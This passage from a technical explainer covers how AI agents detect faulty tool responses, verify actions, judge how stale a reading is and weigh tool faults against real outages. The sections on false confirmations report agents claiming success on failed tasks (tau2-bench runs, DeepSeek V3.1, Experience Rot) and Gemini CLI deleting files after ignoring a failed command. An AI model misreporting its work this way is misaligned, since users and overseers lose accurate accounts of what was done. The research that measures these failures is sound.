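- Fields that repeat a value from the call, such as a flight number. The program needs at least two examples.
- Numbers that are always above zero, in at least three examples.
- Categories such as a currency or a status, with at least four examples and no more than eight different values.
- Pairs of numbers that fit a straight line, *y* = α*x* + β, in at least four examples with at least three different values.
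- Pairs of dates that always come in the same order, in at least two examples.

The program rejects a rule if the records contain a single exception to it. It needs no language model and built its full set of rules in under two seconds.

The monitor checks each tool response as it arrives and passes it to the agent unchanged. If the response breaks a rule, the monitor attaches a note, which the agent is free to ignore. The note marks the result as "inconsistent", names the tool and the field, and gives the expected and observed values. For recovery, it lists the same tool again and any available substitutes from ToolMaze's public catalogue. In one case, a temperature arrived as text instead of a whole number, and the note listed the original weather tool and a forecast tool from another provider.

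On ToolMaze's harder workflows, the monitor flagged 79.6 percent of quiet faults and 1.39 percent of correct responses. An early version that checked only the published format of responses caught 55 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 18 percent of correct responses. Even the later version can produce many mistaken notes when faults are rare. If 100 of a tool's 10,000 responses were wrong, the monitor would flag about 80 of them and about 138 of the 9,900 correct ones, so more than half of its notes would concern a correct response.

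Real anomalies can also break rules learned from clean runs, because those rules describe what is normal. If the metrics tool has only ever reported 12 healthy replicas, the program will learn that this number is always above zero. A true "0 of 12" breaks that rule, and the agent would receive a note questioning the reading when it most needs to act on it. The 1.39 percent does not cover this case, since it comes from runs without real anomalies. A builder should therefore separate rules that no state of the world can break from rules that have merely held so far. A healthy count above the total number of replicas means that the response or the rule is wrong, while a count of zero is only unusual and should be described that way in the note.

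### What the notes changed

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested two versions of DeepSeek V4 and two of Qwen 3.7 on 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows, each with a quiet fault. Each model ran every workflow with and without the monitor. With the monitor, completed runs rose from 35 to 90 of 320 (10.9 to 28.1 percent), and all four models improved. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 of 80.

The prompt in both conditions already told agents that tools might return unexpected data and that they should consider whether each result made sense, so the notes helped beyond this general warning. They also helped when the two DeepSeek models had a budget of 8,192 reasoning tokens: completed runs rose from 27 to 55 out of 160. But 230 of the 320 runs in the main test still failed with the monitor on.

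To find out which part of the note mattered, the researchers attached a general warning to every response, with or without the list of recovery tools. They ran this test on 57 workflows with each DeepSeek model.

| Condition | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 17 of 57 | 12 of 57 | 25.4% |
| Warning without the list | 14 of 57 | 16 of 57 | 26.3% |
| Warning with the list | 19 of 57 | 24 of 57 | 37.7% |

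The warning alone made almost no difference, but adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Most of the gain in the table came from V4 Pro. In a separate comparison, a general warning with the list did about as well as a note describing the exact fault, though the test was too small to detect differences under about 18 points.

ToolMaze's design helps explain this. None of its tool descriptions names a substitute, so an agent that distrusts a price tool has to work out which other tool could replace it. The list supplies that information. It would help less if the tool descriptions already named alternatives, or if the system had no alternatives. Telling the on-call agent only that "this replica count may be wrong" will probably help less than also pointing it to the database's own status command and the load balancer's list of servers.

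Even if the list accounts for most of the benefit, the monitor is still useful for reducing the number of notes. Attaching a note to every response produced about 600 notes per model, compared with 80 to 91 when the monitor decided whether to attach one, and the researchers detected no loss in completion from sending fewer.

Notes also helped little when agents could finish the task despite the fault. In a simulated shop from the benchmark τ-bench, the researchers altered the customer order data shown to an agent. When the order had an impossible status, the notes raised the number of tasks V4 Flash completed from 6 to 20 out of 50. When the net payment no longer equalled the item total, it completed 35 with or without notes. Nine tasks succeeded only with the monitor and nine only without it, so some notes may have misled the agent.

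### Faults outside the learned rules

The researchers designed many of these faults knowing what their rules could express. For a harder test, they took eight kinds of fault from a published account of failures in a working agent system. The person who specified the faults had not seen the rules. The monitor flagged 46.1 percent of these faults with V4 Flash and 45.3 percent with V4 Pro.

The monitor detected faults that changed the structure of the data much better than faults inside believable text. Across both models, it flagged 16 of 20 responses whose values had moved into the wrong fields, but only 6 of 20 with an error page in place of the content. It flagged 2 of 18 with a substituted reference number and none of the 16 truncated responses. None of the learned rules counts rows, so the monitor would have passed the order table above. A builder has to add a row-count check by hand.

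The notes did not improve task completion in this test, where agents finished about two thirds of the tasks without them. The researchers could trace the false content in 122 of the runs without notes. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still counted as successful, so a team that measures only task completion would miss most of these errors.

### "Accepted" is not "done"

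A response to an action needs a different check from a response that contains data. A message such as "restarted" may mean only that the server accepted the command, so the on-call agent has to check the replica itself to confirm the restart.

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened during a surge in pressure and then failed to close, according to *IE Bulletin 79-05A*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued eight days later. The control room light for the valve showed the command sent to the valve, not its position, so it indicated to operators that the valve had closed while cooling water was still escaping.

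The loss of water led to partial melting of the reactor's fuel, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The light was only one of several causes, and backup cooling was also unavailable because workers had left valves in the wrong position. But the Institution of Chemical Engineers includes the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". The NRC later required plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room.

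An AI agent lost a user's files in July 2025 after a similar mistake. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) describes the case, drawing on an account by the user, product manager Anuraag Gupta. He asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent could not rename the folder it was working in, so it planned to create a new one and move the files there.

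The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that does not exist renames the file, so the agent's first move gave a file the name of the missing folder. Each later move gave another file that name and overwrote the one before, until only the last file was left. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to July 21 and treats it as a user's report, not an established finding.

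If the agent had listed the folder's contents before the first move, it would have found that the folder didn't exist. Checking again after the first move would have limited the loss, because the agent would have found one renamed file and could have changed its name back. An agent that is about to repeat an action many times should check the first result before it continues. *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes a similar loss. The user reports that the agent did not count the files or look for duplicate names before or after it ran its script.

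### When the agent gives the false confirmation

Agents also pass false confirmations on to other people and programs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents change simulated bookings, orders and phone accounts. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. The agent's last message claimed success in 45 percent of the failed airline runs and 47 percent of the failed retail runs, but in only 3 percent of the failed telecom runs.

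In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state independently, for instance by looking at their own phone. Advani suggests that this is why false claims were so rare there. This is plausible, but only one of the three areas has this feature and the areas differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

The 45 and 47 percent figures may also somewhat overstate how often actions never happened. Advani identified claims of success by phrases in the last message, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and people who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them. But a run counts as failed whenever the final state differs from the expected one, so an agent that issued a refund but forgot a second request could count as a false success.

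Robots controlled by language models make the same error. *From Language to Action (2026)* compared models' assessments of their own work in a simulator with the simulator's actual state. Every model that failed a task counted at least some of its failures as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 counted every trial as a success.

Asking another language model to read the transcript does not reliably catch false successes. Advani tested five models as judges and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83, so it could help a team decide which runs to inspect. But neither method checks the database, where a single query could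 show whether the refund exists.

### Reading the state back

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana put this kind of query into the software around a tool. They call a tool atomic if its response always reports correctly whether the action changed the world from its old state *S* to the new state *S′*. They study four ways in which real tools fall short of this:

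- The connection times out after the server has received the request, so the action may have taken place.
- The action succeeds, but a query straight afterwards still returns the old state.
- Only part of the action takes effect.
- Something else has changed the data since the agent last looked, and the action fails.

For each action, the builder writes a postcondition *C*(*S′*), a test that equals 1 if every intended effect is present and 0 otherwise. For entering an invoice in a table, the test is

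*C*(*S′*) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is right] ∧ [its amount is right],

where ∧ means "and". A test that looked only for the row would accept an invoice without an amount.

The software sends the action with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If the response is ambiguous, such as after a timeout, the software waits and then runs the test. If the test is true, it reports success. If the result is unknown, it waits and tests again. It repeats the action, with the same key, only if the test is false.

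The researchers compared an agent using this procedure with one that simply retried after an error. Both used Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator, with 25 runs for each combination of task and fault level. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice.

| Task and fault level | Success, retry only | Success, verified | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, verified |
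|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Verification reduced duplicate actions at every fault level, though the reduction was statistically reliable in only four of the six rows. The difference in success was reliable only for the customer task at the high fault level. The invoice rows show why a team should count duplicates separately from successes. With retries alone, almost every invoice run ended in the right state, but at the high fault level three quarters of them had repeated an action.

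The comparison overstates the procedure's benefit, because the prompt told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A separate test on the customer task gives better evidence of what helped. The agent that only retried succeeded in about 58 percent of runs, an agent that checked the state but never retried in about 80 percent, and the full procedure in about 72 percent. The researchers regard the last two as comparable. Most of the benefit apparently comes from checking whether the action has already happened, while each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

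The published procedure misses false reports of success because it checks the state only when the response is ambiguous. It would accept exit code 0 from the Obsidian command that had moved nothing. To catch such errors, the agent also has to read the state back after a reported success, at least before a step that depends on the change.

### When reading back misleads

A query that runs too soon after a change may return the old state. Suppose the on-call agent corrects a setting on the main database server and reads it from replica 7 one second later. The replica may not have received the change yet. If the agent concludes that the correction failed, it will repeat an action that worked. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues allow an "unknown" result for this reason, but they acknowledge that their software can't prevent errors when the test reads old data. Such readings may explain some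 of the duplicates that remained in their results.

How long to wait depends on the system. If changes usually reach the replicas within 5 seconds but have sometimes taken 40, a change still missing after 10 seconds is very weak evidence that something failed, but after two minutes it is good evidence. The agent can avoid the delay by reading from the main server if it only needs to know whether the server accepted the change. To find out whether customers see the new setting, it has to read from the replicas that serve them.

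The agent can also be misled by a job page that lists the restart as "completed", which may mean only that a script finished. Relying on that page would repeat the mistake of the valve light. Even a direct query can mislead if the condition it checks was already true before the action. A replica that never restarted is still running, so "running" does not confirm a restart. The agent should note when the replica's process last started, send the restart command, and then look for a later start time. It also needs to confirm that the replica answers queries, since a process can start and still be unable to serve customers.

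Some actions leave no record the agent can safely read. If a request to send customers a message times out and the messaging service keeps no log, the agent can't tell whether the message went out. An idempotency key makes a second attempt safe if the service supports one. Without one, the agent can only report the result as unknown, and repeating the request may send every customer the same message twice.

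## Working out how old a reading is and what silence means

Any reading can be out of date, as when a query runs too soon after a restart and returns the old state. To work out a reading's age, an agent has to distinguish four times: when the system was in the reported state, when something measured that state, when the tool sent the response, and when the agent uses it.

Suppose "0 of 12" comes from a stored copy made during a planned restart. The replicas were down from 2:25 to 2:30, and the collector counted them at 2:28. The metrics tool sent its response at 3:10:00, and the agent decides what to do at 3:10:40. By then the response is 40 seconds old, but the reading is almost 43 minutes old. If the only timestamp is the one the wrapper added when it sent the response, the agent will think the reading is new.

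The time of measurement can also differ from the time the figure describes. A ten-minute average error rate computed at 3:10 covers the period since 3:00, so a fault that began at 3:09 barely changes it.

| Where age enters | How it happens | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cache | Software stores a response and gives the copy to later callers | The status page the agent opens at 3:10 is a copy from 3:06 |
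| Lagging replica | A copy of the database applies changes later than the main server | Replica 7 lacks the last 40 seconds of orders |
| Metrics pipeline | Programs collect readings at intervals, then group and add them up | The count returned at 3:10 describes 3:07 |
| Search index | A search tool consults an index it built earlier, not the documents themselves | A search for incident notes misses the one a colleague wrote at 3:02 |
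| The agent's context | An early response stays in the text the model reads | At 6:00, the agent still relies on a list of servers from 3:12 |

These delays add up, so a cached page built from a lagging replica is behind by both the age of the cache and the replica's lag. An old result in the agent's own context is the easiest to fix, because the tool works and calling it again returns the current state.

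### The freshness rule of the web

Web caches follow the rule in the RFC Editor's *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111) that a response is fresh while its freshness lifetime is greater than its current age. The server that produced the response can set this lifetime in seconds with the max-age instruction in the Cache-Control header. A cache that passes on a stored copy adds an Age header, its estimate of the seconds since that server generated the response or confirmed that it was still valid.

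The on-call agent requests the shop's status page at 3:10:00 and receives it at 3:10:02, with a max-age of 300 and an Age of 240. The calculation has two steps:

- Age on arrival = Age header + time the request took = 240 + 2 = 242 seconds.
- Current age = age on arrival + time since arrival. At 3:10:32, this is 242 + 30 = 272 seconds.

Since 300 is greater than 272, the page is still fresh. It becomes stale at 3:11:00, when its age reaches 300 seconds.

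A fresh response can still be wrong. If all 12 replicas failed at 3:07, the page from 3:06 would show them as healthy and count as fresh for another four minutes. The age also starts when the server generated the page, so if the server used a count that was already two minutes old, the agent has to add two minutes to the age.

A missing Age header does not prove that the response came straight from the original server. If the server set no lifetime for a response, a cache may estimate one, typically as 10 percent of the time since the content last changed. A page last edited 20 days ago could then count as fresh for two days. An agent can send a "no-cache" instruction to ask caches to check with the original server before reusing a copy, but caches don't have to support it.

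### Lifetimes in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software. Its July 28, 2026 revision has a similar rule. The protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to send a lifetime in milliseconds, called ttlMs, with the results of six operations, such as listing the available tools or reading a resource. Calling a tool is not one of the six. So an agent learns how long it can rely on the list that contains the metrics tool, but the rule doesn't require the tool to give a lifetime for "0 of 12".

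An MCP client starts counting a response's age on receipt, whereas HTTP includes the age the response already has when it arrives. If a gateway passes on a four-minute-old copy with its five-minute lifetime unchanged, the MCP client may treat the copy as fresh until it is nine minutes old. McCaffrey (2026) calls the lifetime "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee" in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced the field. The official Python toolkit sets the lifetime to 0 by default, so clients should treat a result as stale immediately unless the server's builder chooses another value (Model Context Protocol, *Caching hints*).

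The previous revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) defines an optional "lastModified" annotation, which records when something last changed but not when anyone last checked it. A configuration file last modified in March may still be correct today. The builder of a metrics tool should include the time of measurement in the response.

### How old is too old

The freshness lifetime a server sets for a reading is the same for all users, but an agent has to judge whether the reading is recent enough for a particular decision. That depends on how fast the quantity changes and how much error is acceptable for that decision.

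If free disk space on the main database server falls by at most 2 GB an hour and the agent needs to know it to within 10 GB, the agent can use a reading up to 10 ÷ 2 = 5 hours old.

The number of healthy replicas changes in jumps, so it is better to ask how likely it is to have changed since the measurement. If changes come at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the probability *p* of at least one change within *a* minutes is

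*p* = 1 − e^(−*a*/*m*), and therefore *a* = −*m* ln(1 − *p*).

During an incident, the count might change every 10 minutes on average. A reading that is five minutes old then has a 39 percent chance of being out of date. If the agent will accept only a 5 percent chance of using an outdated count to move the whole shop to the backup site, the reading can be at most about 31 seconds old. If the move takes 20 seconds to begin, the reading can be at most 11 seconds old when the agent decides. For a morning report on the same incident, a five-minute-old count would be good enough.

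The weak point of this calculation is *m*. In a quiet period the count may not change for weeks, which would allow a reading to be many hours old. But a report that all 12 replicas are down is a reason to think the quiet period has ended. Builders should therefore set the limit using the rate of change during incidents.

### The last value on the dashboard

Monitoring systems also need a rule for how long to keep using an old reading. Prometheus, a widely used one, collects ("scrapes") readings from its targets at regular intervals and stores them as time series. According to Prometheus' *Querying basics*, a query for the current value returns the newest sample taken within a lookback period, which is five minutes by default. If a scrape no longer returns a reading for an existing series, or someone removes the target, Prometheus marks the series as stale. Later queries return no value for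 it until new samples arrive.

In some cases, Prometheus keeps returning the last value instead. Some exporters, the programs that supply readings, attach their own timestamps. If one of them stops exporting a series, the last value remains for five minutes by default, so a dashboard can show 12 healthy replicas for several minutes after the readings stopped. The stale marker is also missing if Prometheus itself crashes or restarts, according to Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?*, so the five-minute rule applies then too. Teja (2022), in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors*, saw no gap in a graph when Prometheus had been off for less than five minutes.

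The timestamp doesn't show how old a reading is, because a query for a single moment labels every series with the time of the query. A sample from 3:05:30 can arrive labelled 3:10:00. To see when the readings were taken, the agent can request all samples from the last five minutes and check the time of each.

### "No data" and zero

A zero is a measurement, unlike "no data", which means that none is available. Prometheus distinguishes the two by returning nothing for a query on stale series.

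A wrapper that writes 0 for missing data can hide the difference between a replica that has failed and one that has stopped reporting. A sum can hide it too, because it includes only the series that exist. Suppose a healthy replica reports 1 and a failed one reports 0. If five replicas stop reporting and the other seven are healthy, the sum is 7, the same as if the five had reported a failure. The tool should therefore return the number of replicas that reported as well as the number that are healthy.

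| Response | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 healthy, 12 reporting | All 12 replicas reported a failure |
| 7 healthy, 7 reporting | Between 7 and 12 replicas are healthy |
| 0 healthy, 0 reporting | The state of the replicas is unknown, and something has probably stopped the readings |
| No response after 10 seconds | The state of the replicas is unknown, and the metrics tool may be slow or down |

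Alerting systems can mark an alert as resolved because data is missing. In Grafana, a program for dashboards and alerts, an alert rule that gets no series at all goes into a "No Data" state. But if only one series disappears, Grafana marks its alert as resolved after two missed evaluations by default, according to Grafana's *Stale alert instances*, so an alert about replica 7 may be "resolved" because replica 7 has stopped reporting.

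### A slow tool and a dead one

If a tool has not answered, the agent can't yet tell whether it is slow or has stopped working. Distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines work together, have the same problem. Their usual solution is a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running. If no heartbeat arrives before a timeout, the receiver suspects that the sender has crashed. A shorter timeout detects crashes sooner but causes more false suspicions.

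Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no timeout with a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues. The detector records the intervals between recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and calculates their mean and variance. It assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and uses it to find *P*(*t*), the probability that a heartbeat comes more than *t* seconds after the previous one. The level of suspicion is

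φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*t*),

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat. If the receiver declares a crash at φ = 1, the chance that a late heartbeat will prove it wrong is about 10 percent. At φ = 2 it is about 1 percent, and at φ = 3 about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the shop's collector sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds on average. How quickly φ rises depends on how regular the heartbeats have been:

| φ | Chance of a silence this long from a working collector | Silence needed, standard deviation 2 s | Silence needed, standard deviation 5 s |
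|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.6 s | 16.4 s |
| 2 | 1% | 14.7 s | 21.6 s |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16.2 s | 25.5 s |

After 16 seconds of silence, a very regular collector has almost certainly missed a heartbeat, while an irregular one may just be late. *P*(*t*) is how often a working collector would be silent for this long. The probability that this collector has crashed also depends on how often collectors crash.

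The percentages are too optimistic when messages get lost. Hayashibara and colleagues sent nearly six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week, about ten per second. Neither machine failed, but about 0.4 percent of the messages never arrived, and the longest gap lasted about two minutes. At φ = 8, the formula predicts one false suspicion in 100 million, but single lost messages still caused enough false suspicions that raising the threshold from 8 to 12 reduced the rate markedly. Real silences were much longer than the bell curve predicts, so a builder should choose the threshold using a tool's history, not the formula alone.

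A rising level of suspicion allows a graded response. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low threshold, it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker; at a moderate one, it gives that worker's unfinished jobs to others; and at a high one, it removes the worker from its list. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes a version in practical use, which sends a request every second by default and measures when the replies arrive. An agent's software could likewise record how long its tools take to respond and compare a slow metrics query with that tool's usual times.

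Heartbeats can also help when a tool does return a response. Suppose the collector sends a counter through the same pipeline as the replica readings and increases it every 10 seconds. If the counter stopped at 3:04, the pipeline has stopped too, and "0 of 12" may be a result. A counter that is still rising shows only that its own path works. The program that reads the replicas' health can crash while the collector's heartbeat continues, so the heartbeat should start as close to the replicas as possible.

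### Whether agents refresh old results

An agent can apply these rules only if it accounts for how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock prices. In each conversation, the model had already obtained information from a tool, and the user then asked a question that depended on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before that question.

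At least five people judged each version and chose whether the agent should call the tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They scored a model by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that guessed would score 50 percent.

Without timestamps, the models had no direct way of knowing how much time had passed, and the best of the 18 scored just above 55 percent. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65 percent. Most models called the tool more often when they saw timestamps, whether or not a new call was needed. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly judged age by the number of messages. Stating the elapsed time directly helped little.

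Written reasoning did not help much either. The Qwen3 models' reasoning mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4 percent of cases. A general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules considerably improved advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training small open models on the human choices produced large gains, including in scenarios that were not in the training data.

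These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scores also measure agreement with human judgement, not whether the information had changed. But doubtful cases can't explain the low scores, because the researchers had removed them. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving the model the elapsed time as a separate input instead of as text in the prompt.

An agent's knowledge of how to use a tool can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six recent models complete two similar tasks, and silently changed one detail of the tool in between. For example, they renamed a calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted calls with the old name but saved the event without participants.

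Agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of cases when the documentation was complete. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 percent, even though some of them could see the new field name. They repeated their earlier call, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they reported the task as done. More experience lowered the success rate, from 46 percent after one earlier task to 26 percent after ten.

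Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. Telling them to read back the saved result and correct it raised success to 91 percent, but they made more than twice as many model calls as agents whose experience was still valid. An instruction to check the documentation first worked in 99 percent of cases when it was placed next to the request. When it was placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, success fell to 29 percent, because agents followed it in the earlier task and ignored it in the later one. The services were small and artificial, and each change affected a single detail, so the exact figures may not carry over to working systems.

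Xu and colleagues describe related work on outdated facts in an agent's memory or context. STALE, a benchmark by Chao and colleagues, tests whether models and memory systems recognise when a stored memory is no longer valid. Fan and colleagues study "state drift", in which an agent acts on an outdated version of a fact in its context. In an experiment by Nakayashiki, agents inherited memories containing an outdated constraint. They rarely looked at the source record when they could use two of six actions for checking, but did so in 88.7 percent of cases when they could use four. This suggests that some agents can check old information but give checking low priority when they can make only a few checks.

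Comparing a reading's age with a limit is simple arithmetic, so a builder doesn't have to leave it to the model. The software around the on-call agent can store each replica count with the time it was measured. If the agent tries to move the shop to the backup site using a count more than 31 seconds old, the software can query the metrics tool again and show the agent the new result before allowing the move.

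## Weighing a tool fault against a real event

Suppose a tool returns "0 of 12 replicas healthy" and the response passes every check on its content and age. The outage may be real, or the tool may be at fault. Both are rare, so the agent has to work out which is rarer.

### A model of a partly reliable source

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that may or may not be working. If it works, it always reports the truth. If it doesn't, its reports are random and have no connection with the facts. In its simplest form, the model needs three numbers:

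- *h* is the probability of the event before the report arrives.
- *r* is the probability that the instrument is reliable.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable instrument reports the event, whether or not it has happened.

For the online shop, take the invented values *h* = 0.001, *r* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.1. *r* covers the whole chain from the replicas to the agent, including the agent's query, because the agent also learns nothing about the right cluster from a count of the wrong one.

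The calculation is easiest to follow as a count of cases. If the agent queries the tool a million times under these conditions, it should see this:

| | Tool reliable | Tool unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| All replicas down (1,000 cases) | 950 cases, 950 reports of "0 of 12" | 50 cases, 5 reports of "0 of 12" |
| Not all replicas down (999,000 cases) | 949,050 cases, no reports of "0 of 12" | 49,950 cases, 4,995 reports of "0 of 12" |

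The agent receives "0 of 12" 5,950 times, and the outage is real in 955 of them, or about 16 percent. The tool is reliable in 950 of them, also about 16 percent, so the response has reduced trust in the tool from 95 to 16 percent. The general formulas, in which the vertical bar means "given", are

*P*(event | report) = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

*P*(reliable | report) = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*)).

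The result is low for a tool that works 95 percent of the time because real outages are so rare that a small share of false reports outnumbers the true ones. People often overlook how common something is to begin with, which statisticians call its base rate. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* gives a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test is right 95 percent of the time, someone who tests positive has a less than 2 percent chance of having the disease.

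The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate. It is how many times more probable the response is if the event has happened than if it has not. For "0 of 12", the ratio is 0.955 ÷ 0.005 = 191. Multiplying the odds of an outage before the response, 1 to 999, by this ratio gives odds of 191 to 999, which is again a probability of about 16 percent.

The response is therefore strong evidence of an outage, even though a tool fault is the more likely explanation. McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* explains how one report can support two rival explanations at once. Here, the response raises the probability of an outage from 0.1 to 16 percent, and the probability of a faulty tool without an outage from 5 to 84 percent. Both rise because the response rules out what had been the most likely case, a working tool and no outage. An agent that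 dismisses the response because the tool is probably broken ignores a 160-fold increase in the probability of an outage.

### The same response on different nights

Suppose that at 3:05 the team sent all the replicas a configuration change with a one in five chance of taking them all down. Then *h* = 0.2, and the same response from the same tool makes an outage almost certain. If the team had instead upgraded the metrics tool that evening, *r* might be only 0.5.

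| Circumstances | *h* | *r* | Probability of an outage | Trust in the tool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.001 | 0.95 | 16% | 16% |
| Risky change to the replicas | 0.2 | 0.95 | 98% | 97% |
| Upgrade of the metrics tool | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Both changes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 73% | 67% |

A fixed rule, such as "always believe the metrics tool" or "always doubt a zero", will sometimes be wrong. The agent needs to know what has changed recently in both the system and the tool.

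Trust in the tool falls on the ordinary night but rises from 95 to 97 percent after the risky change. Under the formula, trust falls when *a* is greater than *h* and rises when *a* is smaller, so a report counts against a tool if a broken tool would produce that report more often than the event occurs.

So an improbable report is not always suspicious. *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) uses the example of a fair lottery. Any particular winning number is very improbable, but only because it is so specific, so a witness who reports one loses no credibility. Similarly, an order count of 7,431 is improbable because thousands of other counts were possible, but a broken tool is no more likely to return exactly that number, whereas many kinds of broken tool return zero.

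### Where the three numbers come from

The most direct way to estimate them is to compare old responses with what turned out to be true. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) describes this for a new pregnancy test. The maker tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts the correct and false positives. Dividing the rate of correct positives by the rate of false ones gives the test's likelihood ratio.

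The agent can estimate *h*, the probability of the event, from incident history, by counting how often all the replicas were down when an agent asked. The count should cover similar occasions, since outages are more common when an alarm goes off at night than during a routine check. If the alarm came from the same metrics tool, the agent must not treat it as separate evidence, or it will count one reading twice. Recent changes to the system can raise *h* well above its usual level.

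**The tool (*r*).** An error log is of limited help because it records faults that raise errors, and such a fault would not have returned a well-formed "0 of 12". Finding faults that raise no error requires comparing responses with the replicas' own logs. The sample should include ordinary nights, because teams mostly investigate responses when something has gone wrong.

**False reports of the event (*a*).** *a* is the share of quiet faults that produce the response in question, so it depends on how the tool fails. If the wrapper writes 0 whenever data is missing, half of these faults might end in "0 of 12". With *a* = 0.5, the probability of an outage on an ordinary night, given that response, is 4 percent. If the builder makes the wrapper return "no data" instead, *a* might fall to 0.01. The same response would then be much stronger evidence of an outage, with a probability of 66 percent.

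These estimates can be very rough. Suppose the team has checked 400 old responses and found 20 quiet faults, two of which reported a full outage. That gives *r* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.1, but with only 20 faults, *a* could plausibly be from about 0.012 to 0.32. Across that range, the probability of an outage on an ordinary night falls from about 61 to 6 percent. A builder should calculate the result for the whole range, not just for *a* = 0.1.

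The comparison also needs a trustworthy account of what happened. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that this method treats the final outcome as certain. At the shop, an incident review that relied on the metrics tool's own graphs would test the tool against itself.

After an upgrade there may be no useful history, but an agent can test the tool on a question with a known answer. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists testing a dating method on ancient objects that have dates chiselled into them. The on-call agent could ask about another cluster in which it knows that 5 of 8 replicas are healthy. If a broken tool would return 5 by luck one time in ten, a correct answer raises *r* from 0.5 to 0.91. A cluster that the team has switched off would be a poor test, because a tool stuck at zero would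 also give the correct answer. The test also does little to rule out faults that affect only the cluster in the alarm.

### Signs of a fault and signs of an event

A detail of the response can shift the odds further only if it is more common under one explanation than under the other.

| Sign | Favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An exact zero | Fault | Many programs write 0 when they have no data |
| A default value, such as −1, 9999 or January 1, 1970 | Fault | Code fills in such values when the real one is missing, and real measurements rarely match them |
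| The same number many times, to the last decimal | Fault | Load, temperature and traffic vary slightly from one reading to the next |
| A jump just after a change to the tool | Fault | Changes often introduce faults, while a real event would have to happen at that moment by coincidence |
| Ordinary noise before and during the change | Event | A working instrument keeps showing small variations, while a default value or an old copy does not |
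| Effects elsewhere, such as failed orders | Event | A real outage affects customers, while a wrong number on a dashboard does not |

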